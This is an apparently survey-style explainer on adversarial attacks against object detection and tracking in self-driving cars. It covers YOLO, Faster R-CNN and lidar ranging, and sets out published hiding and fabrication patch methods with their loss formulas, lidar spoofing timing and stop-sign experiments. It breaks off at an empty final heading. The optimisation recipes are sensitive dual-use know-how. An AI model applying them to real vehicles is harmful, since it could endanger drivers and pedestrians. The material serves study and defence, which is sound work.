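# Adversarial attacks on object detection in self-driving cars, and why attackers turned to tracking

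## How a self-driving car detects and tracks objects, and what an attack on it is

A self-driving car finds the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs around it with object detectors. These are trained models that take one camera image or one scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and return a list of objects with their positions. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the road scene, the sensor or the data that makes this list wrong. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can remove the sign from the list, and laser pulses fired at a lidar can add an obstacle that does not exist. Research on such attacks in driving began in 2017. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), classified 53 papers, 85% of them from after 2019.

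Most early attacks targeted only the detector. But a second module, the tracker, links detections from one frame to the next, and the driving software uses the tracker's output, rather than single detections, to brake and steer. Much of the later research is therefore about how much an attack on the detector affects the car's driving.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A self-driving car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, with a stop sign at the roadside and another car 30 metres ahead. Its camera takes perhaps 30 images a second, and its lidar scans the same scene with laser beams. A detector draws a box around the sign and another around the car ahead in each image, while a lidar detector draws a 3D box around the points reflected from that car's rear. The tracker links these boxes to those from earlier frames. A prediction module then estimates where the car ahead will be over the next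 few seconds, a planning module chooses a path and speed to keep the gap and stop at the line, and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, a localisation module works out the self-driving car's own position on a map.

Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that companies built their systems almost entirely in this modular way, because separate modules are easier to debug and allow hard-coded safety rules. Companies used the alternative, a single "end-to-end" network from sensor to steering, only for demonstrations at the time. Attack research has also focused on the modular design. More than 86% of the surveyed work targets perception, the part that identifies objects from sensor data, and no more than 6.2% targets end-to-end driving.

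*Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) describes cameras as good at recognising objects but poor at estimating distance, and lidar as the reverse. In the example, the camera image shows the stop sign's red face and lettering, while the lidar precisely measures the distance to the car ahead. Not every car has both. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues), Tesla's Autopilot uses cameras as its core sensor, whereas Waymo combines cameras with lidar, so an attack on lidar points would not affect Autopilot.

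*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tracker works in the common camera pipeline. In each frame, the tracker predicts where each known object should appear, matches the new boxes to those predictions by their overlap, and corrects its estimate of the object's position and velocity. It stores a record of each object, called a track, which starts only after several consecutive detections and continues through short gaps in detection.

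### Boxes, scores and overlap

For each object, a camera detector outputs a bounding box (four numbers, such as the centre coordinates, width and height), a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. An attacker can therefore make it discard a real stop sign by lowering the sign's score to just below the threshold, for example from 0.92 to 0.49 if the threshold is 0.5.

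Engineers compare two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Engineers use it to score detectors against hand-drawn boxes, to help the tracker match boxes between frames, and to remove duplicate boxes.

Duplicates arise because a detector usually proposes several boxes for the same object. Suppose it returns these four for the scene at the junction:

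| Box | Class | Confidence | Position in pixels | IoU with box A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop sign | 0.92 | x 100–200, y 50–150 | 1 |
| B | stop sign | 0.85 | x 110–210, y 50–150 | 0.82 |
| C | stop sign | 0.60 | x 120–220, y 50–150 | 0.67 |
| D | car | 0.88 | x 400–600, y 100–220 | 0 |

Boxes A and B each cover 10,000 square pixels and share 9,000, so together they cover 11,000 and their IoU is 9,000 / 11,000, or 0.82. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.5, it keeps box A and deletes B and C, so the output is one stop sign and one car. With a limit of 0.7, box C would survive and the detector would report two stop signs, 20 pixels apart. An attacker who lowers only box A's score gains little, because box B then takes its place.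 Hiding the sign requires lowering the score of every candidate box that covers it.

Detectors reach their candidate boxes in one stage or in two. The best-known one-stage design is YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced. It divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 per image, together with one set of probabilities for the 20 classes of the original version, and all these numbers come out of a single pass through the network. Redmon and colleagues defined the confidence of a box as

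confidence = Pr(object) × IoU(predicted box, true box).

A high score requires both that an object is there and that the box fits it. On the road, there is no true box to compare with, so the network estimates the score as it learned to in training. The software then multiplies this estimate by the probability of a class, such as "stop sign", to get a score for that class. The base model processed 45 images a second on a 2015 graphics card.

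Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage design. In the version presented in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a first network slides over the image and tests nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each position, or around 20,000 boxes in a typical image of 1000 by 600 pixels. It scores each box for whether it contains an object of any kind and adjusts the box's edges. Non-maximum suppression with an IoU limit of 0.7 then cuts the proposals to about 2,000. In testing, the 300 highest-scoring proposals go to a second network, which assigns each one a class and refines its box. With its larger network, the whole system processed 5 images a second.

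Self-driving cars tend to use one-stage detectors because they are faster. Chi and colleagues rate two-stage detectors as more accurate but say they need more computation, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists YOLO, a one-stage detector, among the most widely used models for real-time tasks, including autonomous driving. YOLO's popularity is one reason so many attack papers test on some version of it. A result on YOLO may not hold for a two-stage detector, which filters its candidates twice.

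### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long and times the echo. As Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives it, the distance is

R = c · τ / 2,

where c is the speed of light and τ the time between sending and receiving; the division by two accounts for the way there and back. The echo from the car 30 metres ahead returns after 200 nanoseconds. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, through a rotating assembly or small moving mirrors, and combines each distance with the direction of its beam into a point in space. The result of one sweep is a point cloud. Lidar detectors turn this cloud into 3D boxes with a class and a score: some, such as PointPillars and PointRCNN, start from the 3D points, while PIXOR first projects them onto a flat bird's-eye view.

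Lidar is vulnerable because of how its receiver recognises an echo. According to Guo, the most common type of automotive lidar uses a circuit that compares the voltage from the light sensor with a fixed level and records the moment the signal crosses it. Guo sets this level at five times the background noise, which keeps false alarms from sunlight below three in ten million comparisons. This does not protect against a second laser, because a strong enough foreign pulse crosses the level just as a true echo does. A foreign pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds before the true echo produces a point 3 metres too close. Real echoes are also faint at long range. The received power falls with the square of the distance, so the same car returns a quarter as much light from 60 metres as from 30.

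Lidar spoofing exploits this, and most lidars on the market remain vulnerable to it, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026). Frequency-modulated lidar is more robust because it emits a continuous beam of changing frequency and mixes the returning light with its own signal, which largely filters out light from other sources. Its cost has kept it out of most cars.

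### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term for images with hardly perceptible changes that a network misclassified, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

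x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is the correct answer, θ is the network's internal weights, and J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, plus or minus one, and ε sets the step size. The attack therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the loss, and leaves the weights unchanged.

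Such a small change can have a large effect because its effects on many pixels add up. For a model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the attack shifts the sum by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has about 600,000 values. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, no single value changes visibly, yet the sum moves by 42. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. In an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, networks still classified about half of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced the accuracy to zero.

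*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change, and that many small steps work better than one large one. Attacks on detectors use the same principle with a different loss function, such as the confidence of all boxes that contain the stop sign.

### What an attacker wants, knows and touches

Attacks on a detector have one of four aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, so that the car may run a stop sign or hit the car ahead. A fabrication attack makes it report an object that is not there, which can make the car brake hard or stay stopped on a clear road. The third aim is to make the detector give an object the wrong label. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a test in which a mirror threw sunlight onto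 a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80. Researchers call such an attack targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The fourth aim is to move the box that the detector draws around an object, so that it still reports the car ahead but places it a little to the side of its true position. Jia and colleagues chose this attack because of its effect on the tracker, although on a single image it looks like the mildest of the four errors.

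The method of attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can see at most the model's outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes three black-box methods: query the model and use its confidence scores, query it and use only its final decisions, or build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers to the target. Attacks can transfer because different networks share many of their errors, though far from all. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits so that they fooled one small network every time, and a similar network misclassified 20.3% of them. When the images were altered to fool the second network instead, the first misclassified 6.6%.

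Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% were white-box, meaning that the attacker needed access to the model's internals, including its weights. Another 24.1% didn't need the weights, though some needed confidence scores or detailed sensor parameters. Only 9.3% needed nothing from inside the car. Real attackers would seldom have white-box access, since carmakers keep their models confidential. The white-box assumption is still somewhat realistic because, as Chi and colleagues point out, an attacker can develop the attack on an open-source driving system with equivalent functions and buy the same sensors as the target car.

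Finally, attacks differ in where the attacker intervenes. Of the surveyed attacks, 63.0% altered the scene, with patches, paint or specially shaped objects, and 27.8% acted on a sensor, for instance with lasers or sound. About 11% assumed access to the car's software or to the training of its models. An attacker with that access could also edit the digital image directly, as laboratory studies of adversarial examples usually do. This is much easier than a physical attack. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that a faint change spread over the whole image is hard for a camera to capture, and that a printed pattern has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. Physical attacks therefore mostly use an adversarial patch, a pattern that is confined to one area but can be as conspicuous as necessary. A success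 rate measured on edited images should be treated as an upper limit on the same method's success rate on a road.

### Frame, track and car

Papers on these attacks use "success" to mean three different things. The most common measure is the per-frame success rate, the share of single images or scans in which the detector gives the wrong output. A patch that hides a stop sign in nine frames out of ten has a success rate of 90%. But at 30 frames a second, with the missed frames spread evenly, the detector still finds the sign three times a second, and a tracker that keeps an object through gaps of nine frames never drops it.

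An attack can also succeed at a second level, the track, by making an object disappear from the tracker's output, appear there falsely or drift from its true position. An attack can succeed in single frames but fail at this level, or the reverse. Jia and colleagues found that erasing an object's detection box for a few frames usually left the track intact, while shifting the box for equally few frames could pull the track off course.

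The system-level effect of an attack is the change in what the whole car does. Even a lost track may not affect this. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops within about 32 metres. If a patch hides a stop sign from 100 metres down to 40 and then fails, the car still has room to stop at the line, although the attack succeeded over most of the approach. A patch that works only in the last 30 metres may have a low average success rate over the approach and still make the car run the stop sign.

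System-level testing requires complete driving software controlling a simulated or real vehicle, and few researchers have done it. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in 25.4% of the evaluations they surveyed, and in only 7.4% of those on camera object detection, the most studied target. By comparison, nearly every paper on attacks against drones included such tests. Most published success rates for camera attacks are therefore per-frame rates, and the experiments did not measure how many of the attacks would still succeed once a tracker and a planner were involved.

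## How an attack makes an image detector miss or invent an object

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so an attacker only has to change that label. A detector makes a separate prediction for every candidate box. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out that hundreds or thousands of these boxes usually overlap one object, so an attack that hides the object has to suppress them all.

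Attacks built for classifiers therefore did poorly against detectors. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) added a patch to a scene that makes classifiers label an image "toaster", but Faster R-CNN still recognised every object in the scene. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) report that Faster R-CNN also reliably detected stop signs that another group had altered to fool a classifier. The classifier had received images cropped to the sign, whereas Faster R-CNN searched the whole scene.

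### Every box on the object has to fall

Suppose four candidate boxes cover a stop sign, and the software discards any box that scores below 0.5. An attacker could lower the scores in three ways:

| Box | Before the attack | Only the best box lowered | Every box lowered by 0.30 | Each box lowered to just under 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
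| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total reduction | – | 0.82 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Stop sign | reported | reported | reported | missed |

Lowering every box's score by 0.30 uses the largest total reduction and still fails to hide the sign, because much of the reduction goes to boxes C and D, which need little or none. Hiding the sign takes a total reduction of 0.90, provided that the attack stops lowering each box's score once it is under the threshold.

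A real attacker cannot set the four scores one by one, because they all depend on the same pixels, but can choose the loss function. Published attacks differ mainly in which boxes they include in the loss and which of those boxes' numbers they try to lower.

### Lowering the scores

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked Faster R-CNN with faint changes to the whole image. Their method, dense adversary generation, assigns a random wrong class to each proposed box and minimises

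L = Σₙ [ f(correct class, box n) − f(wrong class, box n) ],

where f is the network's score for that class in box n. Each step uses only the boxes that the network still classifies correctly, so no effort goes into boxes that are already wrong. The attack ends when no correct box remains or after 150 steps, and on average it took 41 to 47 steps, depending on the network.

But changing the image also changes the proposals, and the network may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU limit of non-maximum suppression from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack. This left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300, so nearly every box the detector might propose later was only pixels away from one the attack had covered.

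Xie and colleagues measured the damage in mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. For one class, average precision combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found) over all confidence thresholds. The mAP is the mean over all classes, given here in percent. On 4,952 test images, the attack cut the mAP of one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14 to 5.92. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, the mAP was still 68.68, so the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes and not from their size.

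Such a perturbation fits only one image, while a car films a sign from many distances. Lu and colleagues looked for a single pattern that works throughout the approach. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and adjusted the pattern to minimise the average stop-sign score across the training frames. Lowering the mean score of the proposed boxes worked slightly better than lowering only the highest score. Faster R-CNN found the sign in all 110 original frames, but after they digitally added the pattern, it found the sign in only 1 of the 110 and in none of the 25 they had kept for testing.

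A barely visible change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked in every frame had to alter the sign conspicuously. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, and only on distant signs. The printed versions were also less reliable than the digital ones.

Stop signs all look alike, but people do not. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. This detector gives each box an objectness score, the probability that it contains an object of any kind, and a separate score for each class. The patch minimises

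L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj.

L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α and β set their weights. L_obj is the highest objectness score of any box in the image. The optimiser recomputes it at every step, so when the top box's score drops below another's, the optimiser starts lowering that score instead.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the score for "person" instead, and the product of both scores. They took the people that YOLOv2 found without a patch as 100% and counted how many it still found:

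| Patch | People still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58 |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31 |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46 |

Lowering the "person" score alone worked only slightly better than covering the body with noise. It tends to make the detector label the person as another class, and one of the patches that used class scores came to resemble a teddy bear. The detector still draws a box around a mislabeled pedestrian, so the planner can avoid it, whereas a low objectness score removes the box.

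Wu and colleagues later replaced the highest score with a sum over all boxes:

L_obj = Σᵢ max(sᵢ + 1, 0)².

Here a positive score sᵢ means box i contains a person. A box with a score below −1 adds nothing to the loss, and squaring gives the highest scores the most weight. This is close to the strategy that needs the least change in the toy example, with a small safety margin below the threshold.

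### Patches that lie beside the object

A patch can also hide objects that it does not cover. In DPatch, Liu and colleagues placed a small square in the top left corner of each image. They optimised it by minimising the detector's own training loss against a label that contained only the patch's box and a chosen class. The proposed boxes then gathered around the patch. A 20-by-20-pixel patch with the class "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 0.98. Other classes worked less well, with "bike" leaving the mAP at about 25 and "boat" at 33.50. Moving the "bike" patch around the image made almost no difference.

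These numbers overstate the threat. Lee and Kolter (2019) found in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the DPatch method never limits the patch's pixels to valid colour values, so its results do not correspond to real images. When they enforced the limit in their own test on YOLOv3, DPatch lowered the mAP only from 55.4 to 39.6.

They suspect the problem is the loss. The whole label sits in one cell of YOLO's grid, so the loss can be low when the network reports the patch but still detects everything else. Their own patch instead maximises the ordinary training loss on all the real objects, which grows with every object the detector misses. Restricted to valid colours, the patch lowered mAP to 13.8. A printed copy also worked in front of a webcam, though less well on objects farther from the patch.

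Distant pixels can affect a detection because each layer of the network combines values from neighbouring positions. After many layers, a box's score depends on a wide area of the image, called its receptive field. This normally helps, since an object's surroundings are a clue to what it is. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, exploited it with patches that stop YOLO from detecting one chosen class without overlapping any object of interest. They also made the detector more robust by limiting its use of context during training. Two-stage detectors may be less vulnerable. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, note that Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, is more robust to local changes than YOLOv4 because its features have smaller receptive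 fields.

### Inventing an object

DPatch already makes the detector report a television that is not there. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, derived both hiding and fabrication attacks from the loss that trains YOLOv3. That loss has separate terms for whether an object exists, where it is and what class it has. For boxes without an object, it contains the penalty

L_noobj = −Σᵢ ln(1 − Cᵢ),

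where Cᵢ is the objectness score of box i. An empty box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.11.

To hide everything, the attacker labels the scene as empty and minimises the loss. Every box then counts as a box without an object, so only the penalty for scoring such boxes highly remains, and reducing it lowers every score. To fabricate objects, the attacker keeps the original detections as the label and maximises the loss, which raises the scores of empty boxes because the penalty grows with them. Unlike hiding, fabrication needs only one box to score above the threshold. Attacks on trackers use a different loss to move a box instead of deleting it.

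Chow and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to about 3% of its range. In ten steps, the hiding attack cut YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) from 83.43 to 0.31, and the fabrication attack cut it to 1.41. These scores are almost the same even though the hiding attack makes the detector find nothing and the fabrication attack makes it report objects everywhere, so mAP alone is a poor measure of the danger.

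A later description of the method, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses only the objectness part of the loss for both attacks, because that part mostly determines whether the detector decides an object exists. Fabrication can also slow the detector down. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that create so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression takes longer to sort them.

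### Why an attack on one detector often fails on another

Most of these attacks are white-box, so the pattern is tuned to how one network combines pixels. A network with different layers may combine them differently.

Xie and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one detector transferred poorly to a detector with a different backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. The perturbation cut the mAP of the Faster R-CNN version it was computed on from 58.70 to 3.61. It cut the mAP of a version with the same design but more training data from 61.07 to 22.15. In a version with a different backbone design, the mAP fell only from 69.14 to 66.01.

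The stop-sign pattern of Lu and colleagues also transferred less well than their abstract suggests. They write that their examples fool YOLO too, but by their counts, YOLO detected the sign with this pattern in 85 of 110 frames, while Faster R-CNN detected it in only 1. YOLO found the sign in 58 of 65 frames against the sky and 27 of 45 against trees.

Visible patches can transfer better between detectors, though not between every pair. A patch that Wu and colleagues optimised on YOLOv2 cut a Faster R-CNN model's average precision at detecting people from 82.2 to 21.5. A patch optimised on another Faster R-CNN model cut YOLOv3's only from 81.6 to 57.6, and a plain grey patch already cut it to 65.6. Thys and colleagues also used YOLOv2 but reported that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, so the way an attacker optimises the patch probably matters as well. *Network transferability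 of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and Becker, 2024) found that patches optimised on larger models transfer better than those from smaller ones.

Comparing such results is difficult because each paper uses its own models, data and limits. Nguyen and colleagues re-ran five published methods under common conditions, with at most ten steps per image and, except for patches, a maximum change of 10 brightness levels out of 255. The hiding attack by Chow and colleagues reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 by 39%, compared with the 99% they had reported for the same kind of detector under similar limits. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite the attack for other software and used different model weights, which may explain part of the gap. DPatch reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 6%, but the original version was trained for up to 200,000 iterations.

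They then tested transfer with EBAD, a method designed for it, in all 49 pairings of seven detectors. The detector most vulnerable to a white-box attack, a small version of YOLOv3, was the least vulnerable to transferred attacks. It lost 43% of its mAP when the attack used its own gradients, but 4% on average when the attack came from the other six detectors.

In a larger test on 26 detectors, newer models lost less accuracy. A perturbation computed on four different detectors reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN model outside that group by 23%, while one computed on two detectors reduced it by 15%. The four-detector perturbation reduced the mAP of a version of Grounding DINO, a recent model pretrained on images and text, by only 6%, and random noise alone reduced it by more than 2%. Detection worsened most for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which on a road would often be distant signs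 and pedestrians. All of these transfer figures are for faint changes to digital images, and a conspicuous patch might transfer better.

### Optimising one patch on several detectors

If a pattern fits one network too closely to work on others, an attacker can optimise it on several at once. Xie and colleagues did this by adding together perturbations from different networks. The sum of two perturbations lowered an unseen detector's mAP from 78.06 to 67.25, while the two used separately lowered it only to 74.68 and 72.78. They suggest this works because perturbations for different architectures hardly interfere with each other.

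AdvAD, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, applies the idea to patches. It places the patch on each detected object, varies angle, scale and colour at random, and minimises a weighted sum of the losses from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN:

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂.

Each detector's loss L combines the average object confidence with a classification loss and a penalty for abrupt colour changes. The weights start out equal. At each step, the method reduces each weight α in proportion to its detector's loss, then rescales the weights. This keeps a detector with a large loss from dominating the patch. A method aimed at the worst case would instead concentrate on the detector that is hardest to fool.

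Zhu and colleagues compared AdvAD with other patches and with other combinations of detectors on the COCO image collection. The table gives the mAP that remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| AdvAD, optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
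| Same method, YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |
| Same method, Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| Same method, all three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

SSD, a one-stage detector, is the only one of the three that AdvAD did not use in optimisation, so its column tests whether the attack transfers to a new detector. AdvAD leaves SSD at 32.08, about five points lower than AdvPatch does. That gain is modest compared with AdvPatch's own gain of almost 20 points over a plain grey patch. On a second image collection, AdvPatch was slightly stronger than AdvAD against YOLOv5.

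The gain seems to come from using two detectors rather than from the adaptive weights, since removing the weights raises the mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Oddly, YOLOv5 did worse against the patch made using Faster R-CNN and SSD than against the one made using YOLOv5 and SSD.

Every number in the table comes from digitally edited images of everyday scenes. Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on trucks in a driving simulator and filmed printed copies on vehicles and people, but they show only example pictures from these tests and give no success rate.

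## Printed attacks seen from a moving car: the stop-sign experiments

A pattern printed on a stop sign is fixed, but an approaching car's camera records it at a different size and angle in every frame. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested whether one printed pattern could fool a detector throughout an approach. Most used stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and important for safety.

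### How large a sign appears to the camera

The pinhole model of a camera, which ignores lens distortion, gives the size of an object in the image as

size in pixels = focal length × object size / distance,

with the focal length measured in pixels. A full-size stop sign is about 76 cm high. With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears as follows:

| Distance (m) | Height of the sign (pixels) | Width of a 4 cm stripe (pixels) |
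|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 | 1 |
| 20 | 38 | 2 |
| 10 | 76 | 4 |
| 5 | 152 | 8 |

As the car approaches from 40 to 10 metres, the sign becomes four times as tall in the camera image and covers sixteen times the area. At 40 metres, two neighbouring 2 cm stripes fall on the same pixel, which records only their average colour, so fine patterns vanish at long range. Coarser patterns remain visible, but at 10 metres their shapes are four times as wide in the image, and the network's first layers, which respond to details a few pixels across, produce quite different values. The same pattern therefore has to fool the network across many different inputs. The viewing angle also changes the input, since a flat sign seen from 60 degrees to the side appears half as wide.

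### The first printed signs

The dispute began in July 2017 with a paper whose title gives its conclusion. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of them to the sign and computed three altered versions of each against YOLO. They used the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version that takes many small steps, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that usually finds smaller changes. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from two distances. YOLO detected these shares of the printed signs:

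| Printed sign | At 0.5 m (%) | At 1.5 m (%) | Relative to unaltered, 0.5 m (%) | Relative to unaltered, 1.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Fast gradient sign | 57 | 29 | 88 | 104 |
| Iterative | 29 | 27 | 45 | 96 |
| L-BFGS | 34 | 33 | 52 | 118 |

For the iterative attack, detection relative to unaltered signs rose from 45% at 0.5 metres to 96% at 1.5 metres, and Lu and colleagues concluded that distance corrupts the adversarial pattern. The raw rates support this less clearly, because YOLO detected the attacked signs about equally often at both distances but detected the unaltered signs less often at 1.5 metres. Perhaps the attacked signs that YOLO still found at 1.5 metres were the clearest ones, which the attack had failed to hide even at 0.5 metres.

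Lu and colleagues also reported one contrary result of their own, in which the attack became stronger with distance. They computed a second set of patterns against a road-sign classifier and tested these on YOLO as well. With the fast gradient sign method, relative detection fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to the classifier's coarser patterns and argued that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

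The distances were also short. By the pinhole relation, a sign that fills the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet looks as large from 0.5 and 1.5 metres as a real sign does from 1.8 and 5.4 metres. For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs, although it mistook one for a sports ball in two frames. Lu and colleagues argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect a car from such errors.

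These results did not show that a robust pattern was impossible, because Lu and colleagues had not tried to make one. They computed each pattern for a single photograph at a single size. Their loss also pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including box coordinates that have little effect on whether it detects a sign, which they acknowledged was not ideal. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

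### Optimising for many views at once

In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published a method for building such patterns, expectation over transformation (EOT). It chooses the altered object x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original image or surface texture, and t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a rescaling or a change in brightness. The attacker decides in advance which changes can occur and how likely each one is, and E is the average over them. P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives the altered object the wrong label y′ in that view. The second term penalizes differences between how the altered and original objects look in the same view, where d is the distance between the two images and λ is the weight of the penalty.

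In practice, the optimiser draws new random views at each step, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails in some views. Suppose one pattern succeeds with probability 0.99 at 10 and 20 metres but only 0.15 at 40 metres, while another succeeds with probability 0.70 at all three distances. The first has a slightly higher average probability, 0.71 against 0.70, but the second scores higher under EOT because its average logarithm is −0.36, compared with −0.64 for the first. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker can keep the averaging and replace the first term with a detection loss, such as the highest stop-sign score in the image.

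Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. The classifier labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

An EOT attack is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of views, and these ranges were narrow for road use. In the tests with flat images, the scale varied from 0.9 to 1.4, equivalent to a car approaching from 40 metres to 26 metres. For the printed objects, the farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. Widening the range generally requires a more visible change to the object.

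In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied the same idea to real stop signs. Their method, robust physical perturbations (RP2), averages over simulated changes and also over real photographs of a sign from many distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects. A mask confines the pattern to a few areas of the sign, so an attacker can print it as black and white stickers that resemble graffiti.

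One set of stickers made a road-sign classifier label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 test positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames sampled in a test from a car driving at up to 32 km/h. But Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every frame to the sign by hand. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the classifier labelled it as a speed limit sign about 70% of the time.

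### The objection about cropping

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of these signs. Both found the sign in every photograph, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping. Cropping each frame closely and resizing it to the classifier's input of 32 by 32 pixels makes the sign almost the same size in every picture, whether the car is near or far. This removes the background and most of the variation that makes a moving camera hard to fool.

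A detector must also find the sign, and its boxes are rarely exact. If a sign is 76 pixels wide and a box of the same size sits 15 pixels too far to the right, their IoU is still 61 / 91, or 0.67, which normally counts as a correct detection. A pattern therefore has to work even when it is well off-centre in the box.

These are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool than classifiers, but the experiment showed only that patterns optimised for two small classifiers did not transfer to two detectors. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet built a physical object that fooled a detector, but that such objects might exist.

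### Signs designed to fool detectors

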